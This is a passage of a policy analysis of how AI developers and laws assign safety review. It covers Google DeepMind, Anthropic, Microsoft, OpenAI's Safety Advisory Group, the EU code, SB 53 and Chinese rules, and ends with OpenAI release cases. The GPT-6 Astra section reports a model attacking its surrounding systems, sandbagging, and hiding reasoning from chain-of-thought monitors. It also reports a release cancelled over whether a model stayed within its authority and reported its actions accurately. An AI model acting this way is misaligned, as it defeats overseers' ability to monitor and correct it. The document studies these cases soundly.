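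This was a stronger role than the advisory one on Google DeepMind's website, because a council whose approval is required can block a plan, and such a plan could include halting deployment or development. But approval by any one of the three bodies would have been enough, and "such as" allowed the company to use a fourth. Release had a separate condition. For a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level, developers had to write a safety case, and the model could become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) repeated this condition in its blog post on the update, but neither text identified the body.

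The condition covered only general availability, so a company could still have used a dangerous model widely among its own staff. Version 3.0, in September 2025, narrowed this gap. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google DeepMind now also required a safety case review before large-scale internal use, once a model reached certain thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments would also include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

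#### Version 3.1

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). This version no longer names the councils and instead refers throughout to "the appropriate governance function".

Staff assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first release outside Google. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if its capabilities have increased enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. If the model has reached a threshold, they develop safeguards and estimate the residual risk. If that threshold is a Critical Capability Level, they also prepare a safety case. The governance function must then find the residual risk acceptable before the model is released, and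 it reviews any later material change to the safety case.

The function should review more cases than its predecessor under version 2.0, because Google added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A model that reaches either level also needs the function's approval before an external release.

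Some decisions remain outside this procedure. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the function's approval applies only to external release. For AI research and misalignment, it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not further development. Google can skip the capability assessment for a small, private release to trusted testers if the function accepts the remaining risk. Google may also protect a model's weights against theft with less security than it recommends if "we" judge the protection adequate, and it does not say that the governance function has to agree.

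The function has wide discretion in the cases that reach it. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it aims to balance safety with innovation. The function may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case another release may add little risk. Google attaches none of the conditions in OpenAI's similar rule, such as public acknowledgment.

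The change log for version 3.1 lists a new description of Google's internal governance. The description is a single paragraph, in which Google claims a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the new thresholds but calls for more substance on governance. It objects that Google leaves out who makes each decision, how a problem moves up the hierarchy, who can stop a release and how the company settles disputes between teams.

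Google may have left the names out for an ordinary reason. According to the critique, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google apparently did not. If version 3.1 also has to serve as a legal document, Google may not want to name a committee that it could later merge or rename. But without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the right body made a decision. Sending a response plan only to a product manager would have looked like a departure from version 2.0, but under version 3.1 Google could perhaps call that manager the appropriate function.

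### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Google's *Progress Report* of February 2026, published two months before version 3.1, includes a short passage on "governance forums". It says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and approves releases. The forum could well be the "governance function" of version 3.1, since both must approve a model before its release. But Google does not equate them, and their work may not match exactly. The forum presumably handles models that have reached no threshold, while the function also rules on some internal uses, which are not launches in the usual sense.

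In the same passage, Google lists subjects for the AGI Futures Council, its panel of senior managers and Alphabet directors: spreading the benefits of AGI, priorities for technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and national and international standards. Google does not give the council a role in individual releases. The closest older body is the ASC, which also deals with AGI, but the ASC's published remit is about risk, while the AGI Futures Council also considers opportunities. The Alphabet directors on the council may at least hear about long-term risks even when no particular model is in dispute.

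Google does not mention the RSC or the ASC in this passage or anywhere else in the report, including the parts on preparing for AGI and on the safety of Gemini 3. Other evidence suggests that it had not dissolved them. The report links to two Google DeepMind posts that describe the councils, and the company's website still listed both in March. The RSC's co-chair also helped to present the report. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) announced its publication under both writers' names and titles.

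The councils probably still existed in early 2026, but approval of model releases probably belonged to the Launch Review forum. It is unclear how the bodies fit together. The RSC might send the forum a recommendation on each important model, its members might sit on the forum, or it might concentrate on research and partnerships and not review launches. The council could still have considerable influence over releases in the first two cases, but would have very little in the third.

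How evidence reaches these bodies is not much clearer. In a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Google (2025) wrote that outside groups design their own tests of its frontier models and that the results go periodically to the internal team and "governance groups". The report does not name these governance groups. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Google is moving the responsibility team, which assesses Gemini's risks, out of DeepMind, so some of the internal evidence may now come from outside DeepMind.

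### Comparison with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

| Point | Safety Advisory Group | Google's bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedure | Two reports per model where safeguards are needed, with a list of possible recommendations on each | Steps for assessing a model, but no procedure for the meetings of the councils or the forum |
| Power | Advises; the chief executive or a designate may reject the advice or decide without it | The RSC and ASC advise; the Launch Review forum approves releases; an unnamed function accepts residual risk |
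| Membership | One-year terms, with members chosen by leadership; no names | Rotating senior leaders on the RSC; named leaders for both councils; no names for the forum |
| Records | OpenAI keeps the decisions and reasons; employees may ask for a summary | The framework mentions a "record of adherence" but gives employees no right to see decisions |

Google's wording on releasing models is stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief executive can release a model before the Safety Advisory Group has finished its work, while Google promises to keep a model above a threshold inside the company until someone has accepted the residual risk. If a committee with several independent-minded members makes that decision, Google has a real check that OpenAI lacks, but if one executive responsible for the product makes it, Google has roughly OpenAI's arrangement without the guaranteed place for an adviser.

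OpenAI discloses more about procedure than Google does. It publishes which reports the group receives and what the group may recommend, so outsiders can see when a later version removes a provision. Google describes its model assessments in comparable detail but does not describe what happens in the councils' meetings. Neither company publishes a voting rule or a way of recording dissent.

Google is better than OpenAI at naming people, at least for its two councils. Journalists, legislators and employees know they can ask Ibrahim and King about the RSC, and Legg about the ASC. OpenAI's policy names no such person for the Safety Advisory Group. Google has no such advantage for the Launch Review forum, the Google body whose decisions matter most for a release.

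The difference in records affects whether staff could discover a breach. OpenAI's employees can at least ask for the group's recommendation. Google plans to review its adherence to the framework at least once a year and report the result to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", so some record must exist. But a Google employee who suspected that the company had released a model without approval would first have to find out whose approval it needed.

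## How other developers and the law assign safety review

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the safety decision, so an employee would know whose approval to look for. Microsoft divides the review among a committee, an office and its executives. Meta, Amazon and xAI rely on managers, while G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a small board of staff. The law rarely specifies which arrangement a developer must use. China requires a committee for some AI research, but California only requires large developers to publish their arrangements and follow them.

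### Anthropic's officer and chief executive

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its public models and some that only employees use. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a new report every three to six months. Company specialists draft each report, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

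Both have to approve the report, so the officer can apparently block it, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree, or who can appoint or remove the officer. The policy does not name the officer either, but Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, held the post.

The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and interprets unclear passages of the policy. Employees can also report suspected violations to the officer. Having one person apply the rules, interpret them and hear complaints about breaches should make decisions consistent, but a mistaken reading of the policy could survive several stages of review. Anthropic provides some protection against this by letting staff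 complain to an executive who does not report to the officer and by including a board member among the recipients of any complaint about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not set out drafting, feedback or approval steps for these analyses, but the officer's general duty to approve decisions still applies. The next Risk Report must also examine in hindsight any internal deployment that would otherwise have gone unreviewed.

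Anthropic also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee security programs, as part of a non-binding security plan from October 2024 that is recorded on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy gives no such council a role in approving Risk Reports.

#### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above the two decision-makers. The Trust is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the board. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, its members in October 2026 included former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine.

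The board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but still argue for going ahead because rivals' models already pose much of that risk and its own model adds little. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

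A stronger check makes sense here because every developer can make the same argument, and each could use it to justify adding to a danger they all recognize. OpenAI and Google also let their reviewers consider rivals' weaker safeguards, but neither company's published rule requires such a case to go to the directors. The weak point in Anthropic's policy is that it does not assign anyone to decide when the comparison with rivals plays a "major role", so the first judgment probably falls to the two people whose decision would then need approval.

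#### What version 3 changed

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy. The provisions surrounding the role have changed considerably since then, according to the company's change log.

| Version | Change to review or decision |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The officer gains duties; staff and outside experts comment on reports about capabilities and safeguards; the company drops the idea of having the board approve tests in advance |
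| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Reports begin; the board and the Trust must approve a report that leans heavily on marginal risk |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Trust can request an outside review, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | At least 200 employees receive the full report; other staff with regular clearance receive one with minimal redactions |

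Version 3.0 also changed the question the decision-makers answer. Earlier versions listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a model without adequate ones. The company now promises a strong argument for safety only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, it must explain in the Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks leaves two executives far more room for judgment than checking a model against a list.

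In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that they were at first rather critical of the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but had come to see it more favorably. Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a halt, so the company had a reason to avoid that finding. Executives who no longer face an automatic pause can admit more freely that a model is dangerous. Williams and Freund still thought Anthropic could have promised more, and suggested requiring board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They expected this to burden the company relatively little. It would also remove the difficulty over "major role", because the model's abilities would determine when the directors vote.

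The Trust's powers have grown since that analysis. It can now request an outside review whenever it wants, whereas version 3.0 required one only if a report was heavily redacted and covered a model close to automating AI research. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they have broad rights to publish, except for confidential information. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may already have acted by the time they finish. Anthropic says it wants to move toward completing the review before it acts.

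*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate legal document, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the procedure for Risk Reports covers internal models that the framework does not.

### Microsoft's committee, office and executives

Microsoft created its advisory Aether committee in 2017. Its members are researchers, engineers and other specialists whose main jobs are elsewhere in the company. In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent unit that writes company-wide rules and reviews difficult projects. Senior managers oversee the program through a Responsible AI Council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

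The office runs the Sensitive Uses review. Staff must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A system for screening job applicants would qualify on the first ground. The reviewers advise the project team and can impose requirements beyond Microsoft's general standard.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of May 2024 lists more than 900 submissions for review since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI. At almost six cases a week, it makes sense for a full-time office to handle the routine work and for the committee to advise on harder questions. The figures suggest that people use the process, and OpenAI and Google publish less about their councils. But the totals count only submissions, so they do not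 measure how many projects the office changed or stopped.

Sensitive Uses reviews concern particular applications, while Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 sets out a separate procedure for its most capable models. Staff assess a model's abilities before and after adding safeguards and recommend whether to deploy it. They have to argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. As at OpenAI, specialists advise and an executive decides, but Microsoft's framework does not guarantee a standing committee a role between those steps. It also does not specify how senior the delegates must be. Microsoft has also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI.

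### Managers at Meta, Amazon and xAI

Meta, Amazon and xAI all published frontier safety policies in 2025, and none of the three set up a council like Google DeepMind's.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta gives the release decision to a leadership team. Research and product teams first review an assessment of the residual risk, with help from reviewers in other disciplines when needed. The leaders can then ask for more tests or information, require better safeguards, or approve the release. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk level, and to withhold a high-risk model from release until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The framework does not identify the leaders by name or post, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them is independent of the people who built the model.

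Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, is more specific. When a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, staff must report it to the senior vice president for the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the plan for safeguards, approve the safeguards before deployment and consider the safety evaluation when they decide whether to launch. The senior vice president has the most obvious interest in a launch, while the other two have jobs that train them to look for problems. Including them helps only if they can delay a release, and Amazon does not explain whether either can do so alone.

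In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI wrote that it intended to appoint "risk owners", with one person responsible for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A named owner is easy to hold to account if something in that area goes wrong, but some dangers fall under more than one area. A model that escapes human control by breaking into other computers is a problem for two owners, and someone has to judge the total risk before a release. The framework does not give the owners a collective vote or a clear right to stop a launch.

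### G42's governance board

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* of February 2025 lists the posts that make up its Frontier AI Governance Board:

- the chief responsible AI officer
- the head of responsible AI
- the head of technology risk
- the general counsel

The committee is made up of staff rather than directors, despite its name. It oversees the company's frontier models, reviews safety protocols and risk assessments, and handles decisions that other staff refer to it.

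G42's board has no seat for the head of a product or research division. Its members should therefore feel less pressure to defend a launch date, but they may also know less about how a model works or what a delay would cost. The four members may not all be independent of one another, since the head of responsible AI would normally work under the chief responsible AI officer. They could also split evenly, and G42 does not explain how the board would settle a tie or whether the chief executive could overrule its decisions.

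### What the law requires

#### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, rights or society. Developers can show they meet this duty by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must satisfy the Act another way. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

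That chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- **Oversight** means supervising the whole process. A committee of the board can do this, or another suitably independent body such as a council.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. This belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research.
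- **Support and monitoring** means helping with the risk work and checking on it. It belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means giving the overseers evidence that the process works. An internal audit department would usually do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that assigns the roles this way is presumed to meet this part of the code, and smaller companies have easier terms. The main aim is to separate the person who creates a risk from the person who checks it. A chief science officer who also served as Responsible Scaling Officer would be a poor fit for the third role, because running research disqualifies an executive from it. The company could give that role to someone else, much as OpenAI gave European oversight to its Irish directors.

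The code does not require a staff council like those described in earlier sections. Such a council could serve as the overseer only if it counted as independent, which would be hard to argue when its chair runs the company's operations. It might fit better under support and monitoring, led by an executive outside research and product development.

#### California's duty to describe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use "internal governance practices" to make sure they carry out their safety processes. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to release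 a model or use it extensively inside the company.

A developer could satisfy these clauses with a committee, a single officer or a chain of managers. The law does not require the reviewers to be independent, and it does not give them power to stop a release. But it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promises in its framework to get committee approval before every release could therefore be penalized for releasing a model without that approval.

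That gives the law some force, but it also rewards vague drafting, because a developer that names a committee and gives it a veto has created a rule it can break. Using separate documents for legal compliance adds to the problem. Anthropic's detailed procedure for its officer and chief executive is in a voluntary policy, and Anthropic writes that it addresses requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The attorney general may have an easier case against a company that breaks a thinner compliance framework than against one that breaks a more demanding voluntary policy.

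#### China's duty to have a committee

China goes further by requiring some organizations to have an ethics committee. Under trial measures for science and technology ethics review, which ten government bodies issued in 2023, companies, universities and other organizations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set one up if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. The measures took effect in December 2023.

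A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law. It must include both men and women, and people from outside the organization. Members serve for up to five years and may be reappointed. At least five must attend a review meeting, and approval takes two-thirds of those present. The committee decides whether to approve a project, require changes or reject it. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a quorum or voting rule for its councils.

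For some research, a second group of experts must review the committee's approval. Such research includes work on algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes, and on highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed further measures specifically for AI that would keep the committee model, add criteria such as fairness, controllability and transparency, and allow organizations to use outside ethics service centers for reviews.

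The Chinese rules cover research ethics in general, so a committee may spend its time on privacy or experiments with human subjects rather than on whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. A legal duty to meet also doesn't guarantee that members will challenge the employer that appoints them. Still, a company breaks a definite rule if it has no committee or ignores a rejection. Under SB 53, the same conduct would be a violation only if the company had promised to act differently.

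### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that includes a committee of directors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

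The companies agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of technical controls on models during training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an "independent committee of the board of directors" designated by each company, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The committee receives reports from the teams and the auditors and must make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

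Like the European code, this arrangement has people who manage the risk, people who check them and directors who oversee both, but it requires less detail. The accord does not define "independent" or require the committee to approve a release. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two companies could therefore conduct very different reviews and both claim to comply.

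OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks like the kind of body the accord describes. Google's AGI Futures Council would be a poor match because it includes senior managers as well as directors. Anthropic's Trust has more power than many board committees but is separate from the board, so Anthropic would also need to designate a committee of directors. A staff safety council could give the directors information, but the accord doesn't require one.

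The accord is not legally enforceable, but Londono (2026) argues in a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break public commitments of this kind. Such a case would probably be easier to bring over the board committee than over "robust" controls, because it is easier to establish whether a committee exists than whether controls are robust.

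The signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law. Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed legislation that relies more on outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put forward five principles, including testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. None of the five is specifically about internal committees.

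### Committees, officers and layers compared

The arrangements fall into three broad models. Meta and Amazon are between the first two because a few senior managers decide together but do not form a standing body with a published remit.

| | Committee | Single officer | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | G42's governance board; Chinese ethics committees | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive; xAI's risk owners | Microsoft; the European code; the White House accord |
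| Who decides | The members in China; G42 does not say whether its chief executive can overrule the board | The officer and chief executive at Anthropic; unclear at xAI | Executives, with specialists below them and, in the code and the accord, independent overseers above |
| Typical product | A decision on a project or risk assessment | An approved Risk Report at Anthropic | A recommendation to executives, and audit reports to the overseers |
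| Main advantage | Several people have to consider the evidence | It is clear whom to hold responsible | People who create a risk do not have to check it alone |
| Main weakness | Members can blame one another or defer to the most senior | One person's mistake or conflict of interest matters more | A warning can get lost on its way up |
| Often undisclosed | Dissent and, at companies, voting rules | How the officer is appointed and removed | Which layer can stop a release, and how often it has done so |

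## What published release records show about committee decisions

Policies describe how a safety review should work. System cards and release announcements are the closest thing to a public account of a review that took place. OpenAI's cards are especially useful because OpenAI sometimes names the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in them.

A system card can cover three decisions: whether the model crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether to release it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises leadership on all three, but OpenAI often writes "we determined" or "we believe", where "we" could mean the SAG, OpenAI's leadership, or the staff who ran the tests.

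### OpenAI's cases from o1 to GPT-6.2

| Model | Question | Evidence | Finding, and whom OpenAI credited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | How should OpenAI rate the model's risk under the beta framework? | Tests in the beta's four risk areas | The SAG recommended a rating of medium overall | Released |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Could it help a novice create a biological threat? | No definite proof that it could | The company treated it as High, as a precaution | Released with the safeguards for High |
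| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Could an attacker retrain the model to reach High? | OpenAI's own attempt to do so | The SAG concluded that it did not reach High | Weights published |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Had it reached High in cybersecurity? | OpenAI could not rule it out | The company treated it as High, as a precaution | Released; critics disputed the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Had it reached Critical in cybersecurity, and were its safeguards sufficient? | Automated tests, expert trials and outside testing | The company found it Critical; the SAG made a recommendation on safeguards, and leadership found them sufficient | Released in stages, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
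| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Did it stay within its authority and report its actions accurately? | Internal safety tests | Press reports credit the company and name no committee | October release canceled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Which thresholds had it reached? | Tests in all three tracked areas | "We determined": Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and in AI self-improvement | Released |

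The o1 decision was made under the older system of risk ratings. That system allowed a release only if every area was rated medium or lower after mitigations, so a single high rating would have blocked o1.

With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI began treating a model as High without first proving that it was. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, the company had already set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A precautionary finding makes a committee's work easier in one respect, because members who disagree about what a model can do may still agree to apply the safeguards, though they then have to judge whether the safeguards work.

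The SAG's conclusion probably mattered most for gpt-oss. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and OpenAI cannot monitor those users or take the model back. Most of the safeguards that made ChatGPT agent acceptable were therefore unavailable. If the SAG had found that a retrained gpt-oss reached High, it could have recommended few conditions that would make publication safe.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

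OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which made the model subject to three main safeguard requirements in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Any such model must have security controls, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protection against misalignment that its framework required, and alleged that this violated California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that the requirement's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to cover models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that autonomy.

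The framework partly supports both sides. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI lists the misalignment requirement without any condition about autonomy, which supports the critics. The condition appears in the neighboring column, where OpenAI explains that a model with High cyber ability could get around monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which favors its own reading.

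One way to reconcile the two readings is in an appendix, where OpenAI lists several arguments that staff can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One argument is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. On this reading, OpenAI could rely on the model's limits, but staff would have to make that case in a Safeguards Report and the SAG would have to judge it. The critics' objection is therefore much weaker if the SAG reviewed evidence on autonomy and found it convincing than if OpenAI skipped the argument altogether.

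The case also exposes a gap in the rules, because OpenAI does not say who decides what an unclear safeguard requirement means. The SAG has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and its general duty to oversee adherence might extend to interpreting safeguard requirements. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets unclear requirements. If OpenAI's leadership can choose the interpretation after a model is ready, a committee's finding that the model is High may require less than it appears to.

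### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published four statements and a long system card on Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026. Together they cover a decision at the Critical level almost from the first warning to the release.

#### The rule on halting development

For a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had published a detailed list of security practices for the High level but nothing comparable for Critical.

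The rule is less strict than it sounds, because the halt ends once the company has specified a standard, and the framework does not require anyone in particular to approve that standard or publish it. A separate section extends the requirement for safeguards during development to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

#### The August warning

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused Astra work that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

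This was a fast response. The SAG may have used its fast-track procedure, or leadership may have acted without waiting for the group, as the rules allow, but OpenAI doesn't mention either.

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. One possible justification is that it had not yet made a final determination. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described the assessment as preliminary. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that they had the relevant abilities, and it is hard to see why the same uncertainty should not trigger the stricter rule for Critical. OpenAI went part of the way by applying its strictest security requirements to Astra while allowing work that met them to continue.

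Several pauses overlapped during these weeks:

- After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its training systems more secure.
- From 7 August, it paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls. A "significant number" of these workloads were still waiting on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
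- It held back a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

Only the pause of 7 August followed directly from the Critical threshold. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework can stop development, because OpenAI was responding to an accident.

OpenAI also gave working staff the power to interrupt training. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is hardly enough time for a committee to meet. The default is to pause, whereas a release can go ahead without the SAG's view.

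#### The evidence for Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI could not settle the matter with automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far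 better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found two zero-days.

The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra developed a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realized that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

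An outside assessment by Irregular, a security company, was less clear. Irregular ran 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A careful reviewer could have argued for either level. OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. But OpenAI treats every test of this kind as a lower bound on capability, and a model that can break two such different products can probably break others. The designation meant more security work and a more restricted product, which is some evidence that the process can produce findings that are inconvenient for the business. OpenAI writes in the card that "we believe" Astra meets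 the threshold, but does not give the SAG's view of the evidence.

In biology, the same card shows how much judgment goes into the figures that reach a committee. OpenAI used four tests for Critical abilities, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. On one, which asked the model to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. That comparison means little without a good reason for choosing 0.600. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also used a statistical baseline. It admits that setting them was difficult. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model could infer part of the answer from the name of a software variable.

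#### The safeguards

Along with the designation, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the test the framework sets. The safeguards had to address both misuse by attackers and harmful actions the model takes on its own.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems screen conversations for attacks that get past the model's refusals.

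OpenAI relied mainly on alignment to guard against unauthorized action, with monitoring as a second layer. Staff tested whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assignment, using the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the runs that simulated the original test, while Astra never did.

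The second layer had become weaker, however. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

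OpenAI's case depended heavily on the evidence that Astra was well aligned. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so its results do not directly contradict OpenAI's, but they suggest that the SAG would have had good reason to ask how far OpenAI's alignment results would apply in other situations.

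#### The release and who approved it

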